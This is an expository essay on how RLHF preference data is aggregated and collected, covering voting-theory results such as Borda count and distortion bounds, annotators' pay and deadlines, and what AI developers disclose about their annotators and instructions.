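The problem can arise even with only one person's preferences. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a single developer choosing between two models. One model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. The other has slightly better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the model the developer would prefer.

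Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6-10% longer than only choosing between the answers. If the price per judgement rose in proportion, $500,000, which buys 746,000 judgements at the 2023 list price, would still buy about 680,000 to 700,000. A reward model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with a 56% smaller squared error than one trained on choices alone. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the same quantity it was tested on, but the result still suggests that the amounts are more than noise.

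*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that many preference datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak, and that annotators find this easier than giving exact values. Cost is therefore a weak explanation for ignoring how strong preferences are.

### Why the other candidate answers matter

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on data with disagreements like these ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The result assumes plenty of data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.

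The rule can produce odd results. In the earlier example of the grieving user, suppose 60% of annotators prefer a secular answer A and 40% prefer a religious answer B. If we add answer C, a clumsier version of B, the 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (secular) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
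| B (religious) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (clumsy religious) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind and most annotators still prefer A to B. So the winner depends partly on which other answers the developer happened to generate. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. An annotator paid by the task has little reason to do this, but a political group rating a public chatbot might have one.

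Under the theory, unmeasured differences in taste are harmless if they are random and vary in the same way for every answer, because the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit. Religious belief is different because it affects how people judge some answers much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit.

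They also looked for traces of hidden differences in Anthropic's 2022 data, where some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, and measured the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explained. With one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected that annotators had applied different standards, even though it had no information about this. But those standards came from the annotators' instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method would find a difference in religion or politics.

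### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit that a training method delivers. In the example with gains of 1 and 3, choosing A delivers 60 when 120 was possible, so the ratio is 2.

Their model assumes that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, which turns out to be useful. Suppose annotators pick the worse answer 1% of the time when the difference is as large as it can be, and take the gain of 3 as that largest difference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 40 people with strong feelings pick B 99% of the time, while the 60 with mild feelings pick A only about 82% of the time. A's share of the wins is then

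0.6 × 0.822 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.497

B narrowly wins, because the mild group's inconsistency reveals how little they care. Not every case works out so well. When each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^-β)/(1 - e^-β)

where β measures how consistently people choose. An error rate of 1% corresponds to β = ln 99 ≈ 4.60, which gives a distortion of about 2.34. In the worst case, users therefore get less than half of the benefit they could have had. The bound rises as people become more consistent, so quality checks that remove hesitant or inconsistent annotators could also remove information about how much people care. That last step is an inference, and it doesn't apply to annotators who are merely careless.

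The guarantee also depends on the training method. If the model can move any distance from its starting point, the worst-case distortion for RLHF at the same error rate is between 2.34 and 5.50. Nash learning from human feedback achieves 2.34, the best possible guarantee, with no additional annotation. It looks for a mix of answers that, on average, wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix the model is allowed to give, and it does not score individual answers. But an average can be high even when one group gets nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion for separate groups.

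### Do real chatbots escape these results?

Measured and unmeasured qualities don't always compete. An explanation of a tenant's rights can be both accurate and patient, although a condolence message can't be both entirely secular and openly religious. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort to improve a measured quality may also improve a related unmeasured one, but they expect some loss to remain wherever the two are imperfectly linked.

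It is also unclear which qualities count as unmeasured. An annotator who compares two complete answers may react to their tone even if the instructions never mention it. A single overall score can solve the problem of unmeasured qualities if it responds to each quality by the right amount, although Wang and Huang argue that it doesn't, since it compresses all qualities into one number. The total benefit in the three-goods example is also one number, and maximizing it gives the even split. The omitted-attributes theorem therefore fits automatic tests and narrow rubrics better than it fits open-ended comparisons.

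The most important objection is that a language model already has values before anyone trains it on judgements. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is connected to what people want only through its objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar robot, which earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase, because people read unwritten terms into their contracts. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has probably picked up many of those terms.

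In Wang and Huang's model, training replaces only part of the weight that the AI system already gives to what people want. In the three-goods example, suppose that the two measured goods keep their full weight and the third keeps half. The system then divides the units into 13.3, 13.3 and 3.3, for a total benefit of 9.13, only 4% below the best possible. If the third good keeps a fifth of its weight, the benefit is 8.44. The loss never disappears, but it is smaller when training preserves more of the original weight. Bhatia and colleagues' results are encouraging, since preference training with PPO barely changed the values that their models had after fine-tuning. But a model's earlier values come from its training texts and example answers, which may also neglect the religious mourner.

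Developers also limit how far RLHF can move a model from its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine can safely pursue an incomplete objective if it holds every omitted attribute constant. The usual RLHF penalty is weaker because it restricts the overall change in the probabilities of the model's answers, whichever values those answers express.

Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which the limit causes the damage. Most people like answer C best, get a small benefit from A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Annotators nearly always compare A or B with C, and B wins slightly more often than A because of the minority. The starting model almost never gives answer C, and the limit prevents RLHF from changing that. RLHF therefore leads the model to give B rather than A, although A has a far higher average benefit. Without the limit, the model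 would have moved to C, the favorite of nearly everyone. In cases like this, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β.

The example requires comparisons full of answers that the model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the comparisons match the model's own answers. A developer who buys new comparisons of those answers may therefore be safer than one who reuses comparisons from another model, but this too is an inference from the theorem.

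### Predictions that data could confirm

Worst-case results are weak evidence about the typical case, and a developer could train many models without encountering one of these constructed examples. Still, experiments could test the theories' predictions.

| Theory | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted attributes (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | As training continues, overall benefit eventually falls if an unmeasured quality competes with the measured ones. | People rate versions of a model saved throughout training, including on a quality the reward ignores. |
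| Multitask incentives (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | A stronger reward for one quality harms qualities that compete with it and helps those that support it. | Vary the strength of a reward for accuracy, and measure both brevity and clarity. |
| Limited evaluation (Wang and Huang) | The same model gets worse on unevaluated qualities when it has more tools. | Change only the number of tools. |
| Strength of feeling (Whitfill and Slocum) | Strength labels change which improvements a model makes. | Train on the same pairs with and without the labels. |
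| Borda count (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Adding a third answer can reverse the scores of the first two. | Keep the annotators and add a weak candidate answer. |
| Distortion (Gölz and colleagues) | Nash learning never loses more than the bound allows, while RLHF sometimes does. | Simulate users with known preferences and compare the methods. |

Whitfill and Slocum have already run a test of this kind and found that models trained with their strength labels did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, than models trained on choices alone. But Arena-Hard measures general answer quality, so the result doesn't show whether the labels protected any particular value.

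To test whether cost is the cause, researchers would have to give several teams the same model and budget, charge them realistic prices for judging each quality, and let them choose which judgments to buy. If the teams mostly skipped the expensive qualities and their models then got worse specifically on those, the result would strongly support the second inference about annotation budgets.

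## What studies of data workers show about the judgements they give

Annotators who could lose pay over a slow or unusual answer have a reason to report something other than what they prefer. Theories about unmeasured values mostly assume that annotators report their preferences, apart from random mistakes. Researchers, unions and journalists have documented low pay, short deadlines and unexplained rejections, but they have much less evidence on how these conditions change annotators' judgements, and almost none on how they change a trained model.

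### Pay, deadlines and unclear standards in the United States

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. "Data worker" is a broader term than "annotator". Some respondents graded chatbot answers, while others rated search results, checked content for safety or wrote technical documents.

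Their median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such periods. Training was unpaid for 26%, and the tests to qualify for a project were unpaid for 53%.

Deadlines probably affect judgements more directly than wages do. Sixty-nine percent of the respondents had to finish each task within an estimated time, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A former annotator on the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the annotator earned nothing for it. A worker at the vendor Telus described a similar rule, under which ten minutes spent on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay.

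Only 14% of respondents found their employer's standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents, usually without pay. One former Outlier annotator said that the projects were subjective but that "they like to say it is objective". A reviewer with no expertise in business had marked down this annotator, who was an expert in it. Managers often advised annotators to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing, because appeals took too much work.

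The percentages may not hold for US data workers in general. TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* recruited volunteers through social media and worker networks, and listed helping organisations to "build worker power" among its goals. People with complaints had more reason to take part. The individual accounts are still useful evidence that these practices exist.

### Clients' instructions and annotators' views

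Conditions outside the US are often worse. In 2023, TIME reported on an Oxford Internet Institute study of 15 platforms, which surveyed 752 workers in 94 countries. All 15 platforms fell short of basic standards of fair work. But a badly paid annotator may still give an honest opinion, so researchers also have to look at how clients control the work.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, did fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia to study how clients' needs became tasks and quality standards. The Buenos Aires company had about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. Some annotators labelled images, and others confirmed or corrected the labels.

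In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada examined data work outsourced to Venezuela and Argentina. They analysed task instructions, interviewed data workers, managers and clients, and observed crowdsourcing platforms and an outsourcing company. They found that clients used instructions to impose their own interpretation of the data, and that poverty left workers no option but to obey.

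A fixed interpretation is useful when annotators mark traffic lights in a photo, but it matters more when they choose between two condolence messages, one of them religious. If the instructions say that the better answer is the one suitable for users of any faith, the client has ruled out the religious message before an annotator sees it. When annotators correctly follow that rule, the data contains the client's view and is not evidence of their own.

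Miceli also helped set up the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces and publish the results. Their accounts can reveal practices that an outsider wouldn't know to ask about, but can't show how common those practices are.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025. They describe a pattern in poorer countries that they call performative alignment, in which annotators who fear losing their pay suppress their own cultural views and try to guess "what the requester wants". Some of the research they cite comes from South Asia, where norms at home lead some women to annotate in secret, on cheap devices. The review covers many kinds of annotation and does not estimate how often annotators guess this way when they compare chatbot answers.

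### Projects that start and stop without notice

Higher pay does not remove the pressure. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature about the Mercor contractor Katya published in March by The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce AI training data. According to 凤凰网's translation of the article, nearly all of them said that as projects went on, the demands grew while the time limits and pay shrank.

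After Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, she joined one where she judged chatbots' conversations with users, including whether the tone was appropriate. Managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone would rush to complete as many as possible before they ran out. A later project closely resembled her first, but she had to do harder work in the same time for $8 an hour less.

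Chris, a former television writer, worked under software that tracked his activity to the second, and Mercor could deduct any time it classed as unproductive. He saw colleagues say in the group chat that they had exceeded a time limit, and by the next day they were gone. He began to switch off the timer while he read instructions, and he finished slow tasks for free. Mercor's records would therefore show him working faster than he did. If managers use such records to set deadlines, one annotator's unpaid work could leave others with less time.

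A retail expert had to write requests that AI models couldn't handle. Because the time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help with the thinking, and had another chatbot check whether the result sounded human.

Mercor said that it needs the software to record hours accurately and to stop cheating, by which it means using AI. Data vendors ban AI because their customers are paying for human expertise. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, September 2026) covered reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts had lost their jobs for using AI. But AWU-CWA and TechEquity include an account from an annotator at GlobalLogic, a Google vendor, who said that managers had told him to ask Google's chatbot Gemini when he didn't know something, because research took too long. In both cases,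 a judgement that the developer counts as human may partly come from a chatbot.

These accounts come from people who agreed to talk to a journalist, mostly under false names because they feared retaliation. They can't show how many Mercor projects run this way, but they suggest that a good hourly rate gives workers little security when their next hour of work is uncertain. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes similar insecurity among experts who earn $150 an hour or more.

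### How pressure could change a recorded preference

Some annotation requires very personal judgements. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account by someone from the television industry, users asked a chatbot whether their feelings were justified and whether they were lovable. The writer graded each reply from 1 to 5 and had to justify the grade.

Suppose an annotator doing similar work has five minutes to choose between a secular and a religious condolence. She finds the religious one more comforting. But she is paid by the task, and if a reviewer rejects her choice, she may earn nothing. She suspects that a technology company prefers the secular answer, so she picks it. Her preference pair looks the same as one from an annotator who preferred the secular answer.

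There is good evidence that payment can depend on speed and that clients can reject work without explanation. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a company called AI Insights that posted more than 70,000 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and rejected all the work. The annotators were not paid, but the company could keep their work. Their approval ratings also fell, which can exclude them from future jobs because most clients on the site require a rating of at least 99%. An annotator with 5,000 approved tasks and no earlier rejections would fall below 99% after 51 rejections.

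Munir and colleagues reviewed research in which data workers guessed what the client wanted. Nobody knows how common this is in preference work, but its effect could be large. Suppose annotators split 60/40 in favour of the secular condolence, but half of the minority also choose it because they think the client wants them to. The recorded split becomes 80/20, which makes the minority appear half its true size, and the gap in scores rises from 0.41 to about 1.39.

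It is harder to show that annotators lose sight of their own views. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes an experiment with a new interface that asked annotators on the research platform Prolific to connect their judgements to their identities and memories. Some did not, partly because crowd work rewards speed over introspection. Some annotators' first ratings of fairness differed from what they said after reflecting, so a quick answer may not match someone's considered view. But the request to think about identity could itself have changed their opinions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of haste.

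### Why honest disagreement can look like carelessness

Clients have reason to check annotators' work because some of it is careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this carelessness as moral hazard, in which one party pays for another's effort but can't observe it. Careful work takes the annotator more effort, while the developer gets most of the benefit.

In their model, an annotator either treats a pair carefully and reports a real preference, or picks an answer at random. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and annotators are careful half the time. A's share of the recorded choices is then

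0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

Carelessness has reduced the gap in scores from 0.41 to 0.20. Random answers pull the result towards an even split, whereas annotators who guess what the client wants can push it towards that guess.

A developer can check how carefully annotators label images by comparing some of their labels with known correct answers, but preferences have no correct answers. The quality of the finished model doesn't reveal much about an annotator's care either, since it depends on many annotators and becomes apparent only later. Developers often have experts check a sample of the work instead. Liu and colleagues argue that these checks perform poorly because annotators have different preferences, and propose checking whether each annotator's own judgements are consistent.

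The difference matters most when people sincerely disagree about a pair. The table is based on the assumption that careful annotators hold firm views and that the expert prefers the secular condolence.

| Annotator | Agrees with the expert | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers the secular answer | 100% | 100% |
| Careful, prefers the religious answer | 0% | 100% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |

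The expert check ranks the careful religious annotator below someone who isn't reading the answers. Most sets of checks also include uncontroversial pairs, which makes the problem less obvious. If one pair in five is contested, the religious annotator agrees with the expert 80% of the time, so a project with a pass mark of 90% would still lose that annotator. This consequence for minority views is an inference from the model, but Munir and colleagues similarly argue that high scores on the standard measures of agreement between annotators require a project to remove the people or labels that diverge.

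Checks also cost money, since each repeated question uses up a judgement that could have covered a new pair. Liu and colleagues calculate how much checking a developer needs for performance pay to work well. They compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both schemes fall short of what a developer could achieve if it could directly observe how carefully annotators work, but the shortfall shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows. It is roughly proportional to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and to 1/n for steadily rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the fixed bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay.

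Self-consistency checks have their own weaknesses. An annotator would pass by always picking the longer answer or always guessing what the client wants, and one who is torn between two good answers might fail. Such a filter can also change the results substantially. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

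Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers don't express a real preference, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. But the theory of Gölz and colleagues suggests that inconsistency may also indicate how little is at stake for someone. The shift shows that the filter affects the recorded values, but not whether the filtered or unfiltered values are closer to what people want.

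Spending less on checks can help preserve disagreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Anthropic's 2022 paper, reports that the company did not select annotators for agreement, though it banned a few who did very poor work. Value for money was one of the company's stated reasons. In a passage quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the researchers hoped that diverse data would give a return on investment comparable to that of a smaller dataset with more checking. The cheaper method left more room for minority views but probably also let in more careless answers.

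### From working conditions to a trained model

No published study appears to have trained models on judgements made under different working conditions and compared the models' values. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that working conditions could affect those values because annotators under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

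In one of their examples, strain affects 20% of judgements and raises the probability of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points:

0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

An even split becomes 53/47, which gives the supportive answer a score advantage of about 0.12. With InstructGPT's penalty weight, training to the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of that answer by about 400, though real training doesn't reach that optimum. The 20% and 15 points are assumptions.

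Hiring more people from the same vendor would not remove the shift if they worked under the same conditions. They would also add less information than the same number of independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

There is little direct evidence of strain among people who compare chatbot answers. Most of the evidence comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see violent and abusive material. Vendors may assign the same people to both kinds of work, but public sources rarely say so, and preference datasets usually omit annotators' workloads, breaks and earlier tasks. Some of these records may soon be harder to obtain. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates,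 Citing Lawsuits* that Sama, one of the best-known data vendors, was winding down.

Outsiders can test part of the hypothesis on finished models. If strain has the suggested effect, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect unusually strong emotional validation in replies about loss or loneliness, and little change in replies to neutral questions. But a company might also have made its model comforting on purpose, and outsiders can't rule that out from the replies alone.

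An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign annotators to either guaranteed hourly pay or pay per accepted task with a tight deadline, have both groups judge the same pairs, and train a model on each group's choices. With 2,000 pairs and five annotators per pair in each group, the experiment would need 20,000 judgements. These would cost about $13,400 at the 2023 list price of $0.67 each, less than 3% of the $500,000 contract in Lambert's example, although guaranteed hourly pay would probably raise the cost.

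## What developers disclose about annotators and instructions

Usually only the developer and its data vendors know whether a chatbot's annotators worked under time pressure and what they were instructed to prefer, so outsiders have to rely on what the developer publishes. The fullest accounts date from 2022 and 2023, and the leading companies disclosed much less in the following two years.

### Ten questions about six model families

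In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) looked for answers to ten questions in the public documents of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents include research papers, technical reports and system cards, which companies publish alongside a new model. They date from March 2022, for InstructGPT, to August 2025, for GPT-5.

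Three of the questions are about values: which objectives the company set for the model, who chose them, and which comes first when they conflict. Five are about data collection: how the company designed the annotation task, how it hired and prepared annotators, how it chose prompts, how much data it collected, and how it filtered the data, if at all. The last two are how the company used the data in training and whether it published the data.

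All six families pursue some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Chalkidis traces these goals to a 2021 framework from Anthropic, which chose them partly for being "simple and memorable". Such broad terms give little guidance to an annotator choosing between a secular and a religious condolence, because both messages are kind and neither is dangerous. The choice is left to either the person who writes the detailed instructions or the annotator.

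Chalkidis found no statement of who chose the objectives for Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Developers' documents rarely gave rules for resolving conflicts between objectives or described how companies selected annotators. Google's first report on Gemma, for example, mentions collecting preference pairs from people but not who those people were. Chalkidis also scored the documents on each question, from 0 for no information to 4 for a complete answer. Only early GPT, Claude and Llama models had high-quality documentation.

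The scores are one person's judgement, and the survey contains some misreadings. It places 53% of InstructGPT's annotators in Southeast Asia, but that figure describes their ethnicity, not where they lived. It also treats OpenAI's customers as a source of preferences, although they supplied only prompts. The original papers are more reliable for details of the two best-documented early projects.

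### How OpenAI chose and instructed its annotators

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the data vendor Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues describe a selection process with four parts:

- Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
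- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a team with broad knowledge.

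The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement and an average grade of 6, but made the final selection by their own judgement.

Selecting annotators for agreement, like checking their work against an expert's, could exclude people whose values differ from the researchers'. But the selected team was not especially uniform. Its members agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 77% in a second group that OpenAI hired from the same sources without the test.

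The second group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers then divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, so most of what the models learned was common to the whole team. But both checks average over all kinds of prompts, many of which asked for things like stories or advertising copy, and annotators could agree on these while disagreeing about condolences.

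Nineteen annotators, about half the team, answered an anonymous survey about themselves. Ten identified as Southeast Asian, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and all but two had a degree. The published results don't cover religion or politics, so outsiders can't tell how many of them might have preferred the religious condolence.

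The paper's appendix on data collection gives no pay rate, but it reports that 17 of the 19 annotators who answered a survey agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. The survey was voluntary and came from the client, so dissatisfied annotators may have been less likely to answer.

OpenAI was unusually open about the instructions it gave annotators for InstructGPT. While collecting training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have required difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request, and that they left those decisions for later work.

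Under the evaluation's instructions, annotators were to decide borderline cases by imagining which answer they would rather get from a helpful customer assistant. This comparison may favour some values. An annotator who would welcome a prayer from a friend might find one out of place from customer service, and so mark down a religious condolence.

Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect that this partly explains why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model answered that nobody could predict the result accurately. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a second model without the instruction.

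### How Anthropic left the definitions to its annotators

For its 2022 assistant, Anthropic relied mainly on US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who held the site's "master" qualification. Bai and colleagues identified the most productive workers, roughly 20 people who supplied about 80% of the data, and chose whom to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. They guessed that people who write well also judge answers well, and they found writing easier to check than choices between answers. Anthropic later also hired some annotators through Upwork.

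The researchers also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, but found that these workers produced considerably lower-quality data. Because this finding came from spot-checks rather than a systematic study, it is unclear how much of the difference came from carelessness and how much from unfamiliar ways of writing or different ideas of a good answer.

An annotator wrote a message to the model, received two answers and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Because annotators wrote their own messages, they decided what the data would cover, and a question about grief would appear only if one of them thought to ask it. Most of OpenAI's prompts, by contrast, came from its customers.

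Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Depending on the version of the task, annotators either asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer, or tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues later regretted the second design. Because each of those conversations continued from the worse answer, the data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but were less suited to teaching good behaviour. They advised other developers to have annotators choose the better answer instead.

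Anthropic told annotators that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Annotators often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Checking a link takes time, which costs the developer money if it pays by the hour and lowers the annotator's earnings if it pays by the task.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 contractors, many of them Filipino, Bangladeshi or American | Mostly US workers, about 20 of whom produced most of the data |
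| Main test for selection | Agreement with researchers and quality of written answers | Variety and sophistication of conversations |
| Source of prompts | Mostly customers | Annotators |
| Task | Rank four to nine answers | Choose between two answers |
| Standard for a good answer | Detailed instructions, with helpfulness first | Mostly the annotator's own understanding |
| Agreement | 73% between annotators | 63% between annotators and researchers |

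The two agreement figures measure different things, but Bai and colleagues call their own figure poor. Annotators choosing at random between two answers would agree with the researchers about half the time. Leaving the terms undefined gave annotators more room to apply their own values, but it makes honest disagreement hard to tell from carelessness.

### What ties, strength and extra labels could have added

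Both companies collected more information than they used to train their reward models. Leaving information out can considerably change the scores on a contested question. Suppose 100 annotators compare the two condolences. Forty call them equally good, 36 prefer the secular one and 24 prefer the religious one. If the developer drops the ties, as OpenAI did, the 40 annotators who found both equally good are ignored, the split is 60/40, and the secular answer scores 0.41 higher. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, the split is 56/44 and the gap is 0.24.

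Leaving out the weakest preferences, as Anthropic did, can change which answer wins. Suppose 60 people prefer the secular condolence, 30 of them only at the weakest level, and 40 prefer the religious one, five of them at the weakest level. Without the weakest preferences, the religious answer wins by 35 to 30, so Anthropic's filter preserved a little information about how strongly people held their preferences.

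Meta made fuller use of such information in 2023. According to Chalkidis, Llama 2's annotators marked each chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and Meta trained its reward model to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger. This would have helped the religious minority in the example if strong feelings about condolences led people to click "significantly better".

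OpenAI's annotators also gave each answer an overall grade from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violence, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion. The company used these labels to evaluate its models but not to train the reward model. Several of the labeled problems were too rare to show reliable differences between models. OpenAI had earlier asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to guess how someone would use the answer.

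### Where the companies mention cost

OpenAI said that most comparisons were each labeled by one contractor because of cost, and that annotators ranked several answers at once to speed up the work. It gave no reason for dropping ties, which did not reduce annotation costs.

The "cost reasons" that Ouyang and colleagues give for the single labels more likely mean that the researchers saw better uses for the money than that OpenAI couldn't afford more labels. They describe the cost of their data and training runs as a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but give figures only for computing. The two training stages for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. A second opinion on every comparison would have roughly doubled the cost of that part of the annotation, but probably wouldn't have changed the cost of the whole model much.

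Anthropic hoped that lightly checked data would be good value for money. It preferred to check writing because this saved the researchers' time, though not the annotators'.

Chalkidis reports that Meta asked annotators to compare only two answers per prompt mainly because it wanted the greatest possible variety of prompts. Meta did not mention money, but the choice makes most sense under a limited budget, because annotators who rank nine answers to one prompt have less time for other prompts. A developer who follows Meta's approach is more likely to include a question about grief, for example, but will learn less about the range of possible replies to it.

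None of these papers tests how the cheaper choice affected the model's values.

### Fewer details after 2023

Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 is the last detailed account in Chalkidis's survey. It describes testing candidate annotators on grammar, reading comprehension and handling of sensitive topics, though Meta may have used these tests only for people who wrote example answers. The report also describes about 1.4 million comparisons, but it doesn't give the number of annotators or their backgrounds. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 adds that annotators sometimes edited the better answer to improve it, and that models generated most of the training data.

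Anthropic says in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with outside platforms, which engage and manage the data workers. For Claude 3, it also lists the workers' tasks, such as choosing preferred answers and looking for safety problems. Google reported for the first Gemini models that it considered diversity in gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but didn't specify whether these included preference data. Chalkidis found no details of how recent projects hired or prepared annotators. Anthropic and OpenAI don't explain in their documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 whether or how they used human judgements in training.

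Chalkidis offers several explanations. Companies may want to protect trade secrets, or may have little new to report about a familiar method. Their documents now concentrate on new abilities and test results. They also rely more on AI feedback and automatic checks, which leaves less human annotation to describe.

The last explanation can't fully explain the lack of disclosure. Mercor's payments to its contractors in 2026 show that AI companies were still buying a great deal of human work, though much of it may go into rubrics and professional tasks instead of preference pairs. The survey ends with GPT-5, so it can't show whether companies disclosed more about this work in later releases.

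### Academic researchers report more than they used to

Reporting in academic research has moved in the opposite direction. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in leading language-technology conferences and a journal. These papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks, ranging from labelling hate speech to grading translations. Few of them concern the training of commercial chatbots, so the results show what researchers consider worth reporting, not what AI companies do.

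The table compares the two halves of the period. The last column shows how reliably the AI model that read the papers extracted each kind of information, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used crowdsourcing | 46.7% | 25.0% | 0.38 |
| Gave no information about pay | 62.5% | 36.7% | 0.68 |
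| Reported annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 0.86 |
| Reported annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| Made the instructions available | 20.1% | 39.8% | 0.43 |

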